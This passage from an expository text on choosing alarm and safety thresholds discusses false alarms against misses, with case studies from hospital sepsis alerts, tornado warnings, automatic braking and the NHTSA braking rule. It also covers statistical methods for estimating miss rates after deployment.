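Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 percent detects 15 more hazards, but staff act on about 17 fewer. Under the fixed-cost rule, a team that considered a miss 2,500 times as bad as a false alarm would choose the 0.1 percent threshold. In this model no such ratio can justify that choice, because the lower threshold produces more false alarms and leaves more hazards without a response. Lowering the threshold helps only while detections grow by a larger factor than the response rate shrinks. Here detections grow by a factor of 1.19 and the response rate falls to 0.62 of its former level, so staff act on about a quarter fewer hazards.

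The fixed cost is also wrong before that point. With 4,920 false alarms, one more false alarm reduces the number of hazards acted on by about 0.0026. At 500 units per miss, that adds a loss of 1.3 units to the 1 unit for the interruption. Under the fixed-cost rule, the 0.5 percent threshold was better for this team. Counting the lost responses, raising alarms only for the 6 percent group gives a slightly smaller total loss, about 22,300 units against 22,800.

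The response formula is invented, and the best threshold depends heavily on its shape. If staff acted on every alarm, however many were false, the original rule would still apply. A designer therefore needs to know how strongly people react to false alarms, and whether misses have a similar effect.

### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means not acting while it is silent. For a perfectly rational person, compliance would depend only on how often an alarm is true, and reliance only on how often silence is safe. False alarms would then make people slower to respond to alarms, while misses would make them spend time checking for hazards themselves.

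Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. After some practice, each did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them. One group had no aid, and the other three each had one that announced failures aloud. The two unreliable aids were each right in 60 percent of trials, and the students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

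| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Average time to report a failure | Detection score (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |

The detection score measures how well students told failures from normal readings, and higher is better. Although the aid prone to false alarms announced every failure, students did worse with it than with the aid prone to misses or with no aid.

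Most of the harm came from delay. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.37 seconds for those with the miss-prone aid. The slower group still reported 93 percent of the failures their aid flagged, so they were apparently checking the gauge before agreeing. They also wrongly accepted about a third of the false alarms.

Misses had no measurable effect on compliance, as Meyer's distinction implies, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Yet in trials with no alarm and no failure, they followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once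 but may overlook a miss, so false alarms could damage trust in the whole system.

Noticeability does not seem to fully explain why false alarms do more damage than misses. Rice and McCarley (2011) made the two kinds of error equally noticeable in a simulated baggage-screening task, and false alarms still did more damage. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, found the same asymmetry as Dixon and colleagues. Reliance depended on false alarms, but compliance did not depend on misses. However, in a mine-detection task where participants had both a human and an automated adviser, the automated adviser's false-alarm rate did not change how much they trusted it.

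These experiments give better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Dixon and colleagues had only eight students in each group, and their false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 80 percent of the safe trials. Hazards are much rarer in most real systems, so a smaller share of alarms is true, but people have more to lose by ignoring one.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015) uses 210 hours of video of 36 nurses and 40 patients in a children's hospital. Only 12.9 percent of monitor alarms in intensive care and 1.0 percent on an ordinary ward required any action. The researchers also measured how long nurses outside the room took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm.

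| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min |

On the ward, the time by which nurses had answered three quarters of the alarms rose from 17.8 minutes in the quietest group to 57.6 in the noisiest. The median response time did not rise steadily, and was 9.8 minutes in the quietest group and 8.3 in the noisiest. A team that monitors only the median could therefore miss how much slower the slowest responses became. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, and either could explain part of the difference.

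AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) summarises a larger study by the same group, which found that the average response time was over 10 minutes and that less than 1 percent of alarms needed action. The study did not confirm the effect of recent false alarms. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and in 10.4 minutes to others, and their responses slowed by 15 percent with each hour of a shift. The researchers thought that years of exposure might matter more than the previous two hours. If so, a short trial of a new alarm will underestimate the harm from its false alarms.

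The number of alerts that arrive together appears to affect how clinicians respond to them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed 430,803 visits to 112 primary-care clinicians. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept each one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders repeated earlier ones for the same patient. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, and clinicians with more patients did not accept fewer.

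If the 30 percent figure held for a single clinician, the number of accepted reminders would rise and then fall, as in the invented model. Two reminders would lead to 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as many acceptances as one, three to 1.47 times, four to 1.37 and five to 1.20. The total would peak at three reminders per visit, and the median clinician in the study received 3.2. This is only a rough guide, because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not vary the number of reminders for each one.

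### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a supplier of medical-records software, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent, but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases.

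About 12 percent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff had to consider roughly eight patients for each true case. Doctors already knew about many of those cases. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. Patient Safety Solutions notes that if staff reassessed a patient every time the score crossed the threshold, they would need 109 assessments to find one case that developed within four hours.

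Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported Epic's reply that the study had used a low threshold, which increases false positives. That is true, but with a higher threshold the model would have missed even more than the 67 percent of sepsis cases it did miss. The main fault was that the model ranked patients poorly, which no threshold could correct.

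#### The second version

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had first tuned it to local data. It ranked patients better than the old version in all four systems. When the researchers set each system's threshold to catch 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis.

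The threshold that achieved this ranged from a score of 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alarms or far more misses than it expected. The 60 percent figure excludes patients who developed sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30 percent of cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses lowers the share caught there to about 42 percent.

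Staff receive alerts one at a time, and the burden is heavier when counted that way. Across the four systems, Wong and colleagues counted 21 to 35 alerts for each one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

Silencing can also hide true alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the same model without local tuning on 31,951 hospital stays, while it ran in the background without showing staff its alerts. There were 6 false alerts for each true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted single predictions. In 62 percent of comparisons, the model ranked a prediction followed by sepsis above one that was not, where chance would give 50 percent. This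 fell to 53 percent with eight hours of silence after each alert. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, and the silence then covers the hours when a warning would be most useful. Automatic silencing can therefore have the same effect as alarm fatigue, even if all staff stay attentive.

#### A system that staff used

 

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, has a better record. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how it works and how staff used it. Over two years and 469,419 hospital visits, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts. Staff entered evaluations for 89 percent of them and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of those. The system caught 82 percent of sepsis cases. After feedback from staff, the version at one hospital waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, which gives up some early warning to reduce false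 alarms.

The 38 percent is not directly comparable with Epic's figures, because it depends on the judgement of staff who had seen the alert. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, when staff confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not. But patients whose doctors respond quickly may differ in other ways, and the study did not compare hospitals with and without the system.

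Randomised trials give stronger evidence, and their results vary. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes a trial with 598 emergency patients in which the alert also went automatically to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent. But *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised study in which a septic-shock alert made no difference. In that study, 39.0 percent of patients received early treatment with the alert and 38.9 percent without it.

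That review also covers an alert that prompted a nurse and a doctor to meet about a patient whose condition was worsening. Among patients close to the threshold, the alert cut the share who needed a higher level of care by 10.4 percentage points. Two of the successful systems gave specific people a task when the alert sounded. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that this is why the systems worked, but a designer can add such a task without changing the threshold.

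### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. When the local rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more, after adjustment for other differences. Few studies link false alarms to deaths, but this one does not show how people responded to warnings.

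Surveys meant to fill that gap have produced conflicting results. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, but the mechanism is unclear because people's beliefs about the false-alarm rate did not match the actual rate. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

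Fewer warnings would not necessarily save lives, because raising the threshold for issuing them would also leave more tornadoes without a warning. It is safer to spare people false alarms without missing more storms. The US National Weather Service did this in 2007 when it began drawing warning areas around a storm's expected path instead of warning whole counties.

### Suppressed braking and unneeded braking

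In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

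The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second, because the company was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The pause was meant for the system to check the hazard or for the operator to take over, but the system did not warn the operator until the second had passed. The operator had been looking at a phone, which investigators named as the probable cause. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

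Braking at once would probably not have prevented the collision. At 43 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop, and this one had about 22. But it would have slowed to below 20 mph if the brakes had engaged instantly. The larger error was the failure to predict her path over the previous four seconds. Uber had dealt with false alarms by delaying the response to every alarm, and had relied on a person who could not react in the remaining time. The company later removed the delay.

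Unnecessary braking is dangerous too. In February 2022, American regulators opened an investigation into Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. In an investigation of Honda cars that month, six of 278 complaints described collisions with minor injuries. Complaint counts don't measure how often the error occurs, since many drivers never report it.

Cicchino (2017) found that cars with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50 percent less often than cars without them, but were hit from behind 20 percent more often. Some of those rear impacts may have followed necessary braking. If both kinds of crash were equally common to begin with, 100 of each would become 50 and 120, so the systems would still reduce the total from 200 to 170. Counting only the 50 crashes avoided would overstate this net reduction of 30 by two-thirds.

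### Who should receive the alarm

An alarm should go to a person when there is time to check it and the person can get information the model lacks. For example, a nurse has minutes or hours to examine a patient the model has flagged. For such alarms, the designer should choose the threshold at which people act on the most hazards in time, and keep the alarms few enough for someone to answer each one.

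A machine should act when a person would be too slow, as in Tempe. Repeated false alarms do not make a machine less responsive, so the fixed-cost rule applies again, provided the cost includes the harm from unneeded actions. A machine can also begin with a mild action, such as easing off the accelerator while an object's path is uncertain.

Graded alerts help when the estimator can separate likely hazards from unlikely ones and people can respond differently to each level. In the model at the start of this section, staff could receive an immediate alarm for the 6 percent group and a list of the 0.5 percent group to review once a shift. If the list does not weaken their response to alarms, they still act on 57.3 hazards from the first group. The graded system then beats a single alarm for both groups if the review finds at least 7 of the 20 hazards on the list.

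The second Epic model would suit such an arrangement. Wong and colleagues counted only 4 to 8 alerts for each true one over a whole hospital stay, and suggest that the model could be useful for adding patients to a watchlist. But *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) notes that the evidence for graded alerts so far comes from single-site studies, which show only that they are feasible. A hospital that introduces them should measure how quickly staff respond at each level, because staff will miss every hazard on a list they don't read.

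## Checking the margin after deployment and moving it

A nurse who answers an alert and finds a healthy patient knows the alert was false. When the model fails to flag a patient, the patient may get worse for hours, and staff may never connect the delay with the model. The team therefore hears complaints about false alarms but has no record of many misses. Salako (2020), in *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers*, names cybersecurity and medical diagnosis as fields where misses can be very hard to identify. A team that judges its margin by the errors it hears about will usually conclude that the system is too cautious. After a miss that ends in a visible accident, however, the team may overreact and make the system more cautious than it should be.

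### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a system blocks a case, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a defendant stays in jail until trial, nobody learns whether they would have failed to appear, one of the outcomes that courts' risk scores are meant to predict. The problem is hard to avoid in high-stakes work. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

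*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart diagnosis, describes a closely related problem in medicine called *verification bias*, which arises when only selected patients get the definitive test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model flags 80 of them along with 90 healthy patients. Doctors test everyone the model flagged and a tenth of the rest.

| | All patients | Tested patients only |
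|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Diseased, not flagged | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy, flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 810 | 81 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 2.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 53% |

The model's true miss rate is eight times the rate among tested patients, and its true false alarm rate is lower than the rate among them. A team that looked only at tested patients would see almost no misses and constant false alarms, so it would be tempted to raise the threshold. Counting each tested patient from the unflagged group ten times corrects both rates, but only if doctors chose the tenth of that group they tested at random. If they tested the patients who looked most ill, the correction would overstate the misses.

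### Looking for misses on purpose

The simplest remedy is for experts to review a random sample of the cases the system let through. When misses are rare, a purely random sample wastes most of the reviewers' time. Suppose 100,000 released cases contain 35 misses, 30 of them among the 10,000 cases with estimates just below the threshold. Reviewers who check 1,000 cases at random will find 0.35 misses on average. If they check 900 near the threshold and 100 from the rest, they will find about 2.7. But each of the 100 cases from the rest represents 900 cases, so a single miss among them would add 900 to the estimated total, and the team would need a larger sample to be sure of the estimate.

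Reviewers make mistakes too. If they mislabel one in 1,000 harmless cases as a miss, they would report about 100 false misses when reviewing all 100,000 cases, nearly three times the number of real ones. A second expert should therefore check each apparent miss.

When doctors withdraw life support from a patient after cardiac arrest, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores its models in the ordinary way where the outcome is certain, and uses experts' judgements of what would have happened for the other patients. It describes these judgements as imperfect but clinically meaningful. They may also repeat the belief that led to the withdrawal, so a team should report results for the two groups separately.

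Planted test cases avoid the guessing because the team knows the right answer. Testers can send a filter requests they wrote themselves, or add staged fires to a camera's feed. If the alarm goes to staff, a planted case also tests whether anyone responds. But planted cases can only cover hazards that somebody thought of, and a fake emergency can draw staff away from a real one.

#### Releasing some blocked cases

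None of this shows what would have happened in the blocked cases. If the harm is small, the team can let a few through at random. Suppose that each month a bank refuses 10,000 payments of $100 as suspected fraud. It picks 100 of them at random to approve anyway and finds that 3 are fraudulent, losing $300. The share of fraud among refused payments is about 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.6 to 8.5 percent. In Elkan's example, the bank should refuse a $100 payment only if the probability of fraud is above about 15 percent, so this bank is refusing far too many.

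A developer can't run this experiment with requests that may help someone build a biological weapon, and a carmaker can't switch off the brakes in one emergency out of 100. They have to use simulation or expert judgement, and accept a wider range of possible answers. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such a range for the average loss in the worst cases, and ranks the hidden outcomes by how much uncertainty learning each one would remove relative to its cost. A team can use this ranking to decide which cases are worth an expensive investigation.

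Letting through some actions that would otherwise be blocked also helps correct the lasting pessimistic errors of a system that avoids the actions it undervalues. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses such errors in a predictor that decides which proposed actions a system carries out and then learns only from those. The remedy is to give every action a minimum probability of being tried, because adding randomness only among the permitted actions leaves those below the cutoff untried. With a minimum of 1 percent, an action that comes up 1,000 times is tried about ten times. Trials of dangerous actions should take place in simulation.

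More retraining is not enough if a team retrains only on accepted cases. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which such a team can end up arbitrarily far from the right model.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a team has found 300 hazardous cases and the system caught all of them. If the true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 4.9 percent. The team can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the miss rate is below 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the 95 percent upper limit on the miss rate after n hazardous cases without a miss is 3/n.

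| To show a miss rate below | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 cases | 93 cases | 124 cases |
| 1% | 299 cases | 473 cases | 628 cases |
| 0.1% | 2,995 cases | about 4,740 cases | about 6,290 cases |

Only hazardous cases count toward the 300, and they must be independent. If the 300 are video frames from 30 incidents, and the system tends to catch or miss a whole incident, the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 1 percent to about 9.5 percent. If reviewers notice only half of all misses, 300 independent cases with no recorded misses show a miss rate below 2 percent.

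#### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculation above ignores what teams usually know before deployment. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, but it needs a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible miss rate before the new data arrive. Few people can justify a complete prior. Salako uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, which needs only part of one. The assessor specifies that part, then uses whichever complete prior consistent with it leads to the worst conclusion.

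For example, suppose that earlier tests make an engineer 90 percent sure that the miss rate is at most 0.1 percent, and that the engineer wants to claim it is no more than 1 percent. The worst prior puts the 90 percent at exactly 0.1 percent and the other 10 percent just above 1 percent. A clean record of 300 hazards has a probability of 0.74 in the first case and 0.049 in the second, so the engineer's confidence in the claim becomes

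(0.9 × 0.74) / (0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.049) = 99.3 percent

An engineer who was 50 percent sure beforehand would become about 94 percent sure. The result still depends on the earlier evidence, but the engineer has to justify one number instead of a curve.

A single miss among the 300 reduces confidence in the claim to zero, because the worst prior then puts the 90 percent at a miss rate of zero, which the miss rules out. If the engineer can also justify a lower limit of 0.01 percent on the rate, confidence falls to about 64 percent instead. The method is also useless if the engineer states only an expected miss rate of 1 percent beforehand. One prior that fits is certainty that the rate is exactly 1 percent, and no clean record can change that.

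### Comparing systems by net benefit

A miss rate alone doesn't say whether the margin is right, because a system that always raises an alarm never misses. *Net benefit* combines both errors using the threshold t that follows from their costs:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of cases

If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, t / (1 − t) is 1/500, so 500 false alarms cancel out the benefit of catching one hazard. The table compares two systems on 100,000 cases, 100 of which are hazardous.

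| | System A | System B | Never raise an alarm | Always raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught | 80 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| False alarms | 4,920 | 940 | 0 | 99,900 |
| Accuracy | 95.1% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Net benefit per 100,000 cases, miss 500 times as bad | 70.2 | 58.1 | 0 | −99.8 |
| Net benefit per 100,000 cases, miss 100 times as bad | 30.8 | 50.6 | 0 | −899 |

System A is better if a miss is more than 199 times as bad as a false alarm; otherwise, System B is better. Both are less accurate than a system that does nothing. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad and cannot fairly compare groups with different base rates.

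Salako shows that the more dangerous of two systems with the same average loss can even have the higher accuracy. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a miss does 500, and the average loss is 0.1 units per case. A system that makes only false alarms is then wrong in 10 percent of cases, while one that makes only misses is wrong in 0.02 percent. The second system looks far more reliable, but each of its errors does 500 times as much harm.

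Another common measure, the *area under the curve*, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. It depends only on how the model ranks cases. A and B could be one model with two thresholds, in which case they would have the same area. Multiplying every estimate by five wouldn't change the area either. Flores and colleagues note that it measures how well a perfectly calibrated version of the model would do, which may not be the version in use.

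Net benefit is also practical when misses are hard to find, because hazards that both systems catch or both miss cancel out of the comparison. Reviewers need to look only at cases on which the systems disagree. If A flags everything that B flags, there are 4,000 such cases here, and a random sample of them may be enough. The team can collect these cases by running the new system silently beside the old one. But if people act on the alarms, the team should count only the hazards that people act on in time.

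### Signs that the margin is wrong

Before a team has enough cases for these calculations, everyday behaviour can suggest which way the system errs.

| What the team observes | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The system often stops where people continue without trouble | Too much pessimism, perhaps from a margin counted twice | Threshold, or the extra margin in the estimate |
| Users rephrase requests, switch the system off or use another tool | False alarms do more harm than the team assumed | Fallback, so that a false alarm does less harm |
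| Staff dismiss alerts, or their slowest responses get slower | More alerts than staff can handle | Threshold, or graded alerts |
| A danger estimate stays high and nobody has tried the action recently | No data to correct the estimate | Data, from supervised trials or random release |
| Reviewers find misses that scored just below the threshold | Too little caution | Threshold |
| Reviewers find misses that scored as clearly safe | The model does not recognise the hazard | Model, with new training data |
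| Misses concentrate in one place or group | Too little data on it | Data, with a stricter limit there meanwhile |
| People often step in before the system does | Warnings come too late | Threshold, or an earlier and milder fallback |

The scores of the missed cases are especially useful because they show whether lowering the threshold would help. A slightly lower threshold will catch hazards that score just below the current one, with few extra false alarms, but it won't catch hazards the model fails to recognise, like the fires hidden in haze.

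Each sign can appear when nothing is wrong. A delivery robot that stays indoors during an ice storm may be making the right choice, so the team should check what happened to people who went out. The same system can also have both problems, like the earlier vehicle whose estimates were too high on dry roads and too low on ice.

### Rules for moving the margin

*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives a rule for factories approving a production process from a small sample. If the process is exactly at the required standard, comparing the estimate directly with the standard approves it about half the time. The rule therefore requires the estimate to exceed the standard by k standard errors, where k depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong rejection. If it is nine times as bad, the tolerated probability of a wrong approval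 is 10 percent and k is 1.28. If it is 99 times as bad, the probability is 1 percent and k is 2.33.

The team can use the same rule to decide when to relax an alarm threshold. Suppose the limit on misses is 5 percent, k is 1.28, and the system would have missed 3 percent of the hazards at the new threshold. With 100 hazards, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so the cautious estimate is 5.2 percent and the team should wait. With 400 hazards, the cautious estimate is 4.1 percent and the team can make the change. The margin halves whenever the number of hazards quadruples. If there were no misses, the standard error is zero and the margin disappears, even though the sample may be very small. In that case the team should use the zero-failure limit.

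The team should also set its review dates in advance. If each review has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a change, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 independent reviews will wrongly approve it.

Tightening also needs a rule, or each publicised miss will make the system more cautious and nothing will reverse it. A team that accepts a 5 percent miss rate and meets 200 hazards a year should expect about 10 misses a year. Chance alone would produce 16 or more misses in fewer than 5 percent of years, so a count of 16 is good evidence that something has changed, but 11 is not. One miss can still justify an immediate change if it reveals a fault the team can repair, or harm much worse than the team had assumed.

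#### When the base rate changes

Suppose the share of hazardous cases rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, but hazardous and harmless cases each look the same as before. The odds of danger roughly triple for every case, so a case that the model still puts at 0.1 percent now has a risk of about 0.3 percent, above the 0.2 percent threshold. Elkan's base-rate correction, which Flores and colleagues also use, amounts to multiplying the odds of each estimate by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. The threshold stays the same because the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm hasn't changed.

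The team often knows the base rate only roughly. If it could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.3 percent, cases with old estimates between about 0.07 and 0.4 percent could belong on either side of the threshold. Flores and colleagues suggest ensuring the model is well calibrated across such a range rather than everywhere.

Recorded outcomes can change even when the underlying risk has not. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that selective labels can create an apparent shift by hiding some outcomes. Successful treatment also lowers the recorded rate of harm, so a hospital that starts treating every flagged patient should not raise the threshold just because sepsis cases fall. Evidence from hospitals without the system can help show whether the underlying risk has fallen.

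### The US rule on automatic emergency braking

Regulators can check both errors before a product reaches the public. The American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), did this in its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets out the tests:

- The car must stop or slow in time to avoid a vehicle ahead. With a stopped vehicle, the test speeds go up to 80 km/h if the driver does not brake and up to 100 km/h if the driver does.
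- It must avoid a pedestrian dummy, in darkness as well as daylight.
- At 80 km/h it must not brake hard for a steel plate lying on the road, or when it passes between two parked vehicles. The limit is 0.25 g of deceleration beyond what the driver's own braking produces.

A car can't meet all of these requirements by braking for everything, which fails the last one, or by never braking, which fails the others. Manufacturers objected that banning any contact would make cars brake earlier, on weaker evidence, and so cause more false alarms. NHTSA replied in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that well-designed systems should not have this problem. In its tests of six 2023 models, one avoided the vehicle ahead at least once in every condition. But in the hardest condition, one vehicle that otherwise did very well succeeded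 in only two of five runs, and the rule allows no failed runs.

The tests for false alarms are much weaker. An industry group argued that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test, and NHTSA calls its two test scenarios only a baseline that cannot rule out other false activations. By the zero-failure calculation, ten clean runs over the plate would show only that the car brakes wrongly there less than about 26 percent of the time. NHTSA also relies on drivers' complaints and can treat excessive false braking as a safety defect. Relying on complaints makes sense because drivers notice unnecessary braking, but it doesn't give the regulator a reliable rate of false braking. Meanwhile, most of the track tests push manufacturers towards braking more.

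The rule is still not in force for new cars. The carmakers' trade association challenged it in court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On November 24, 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that braking systems still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposed extension "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

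The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal. The agency has asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. A rate per kilometre driven would be the most useful figure, because NHTSA could then weigh the injuries from unnecessary braking against those that earlier braking prevents.
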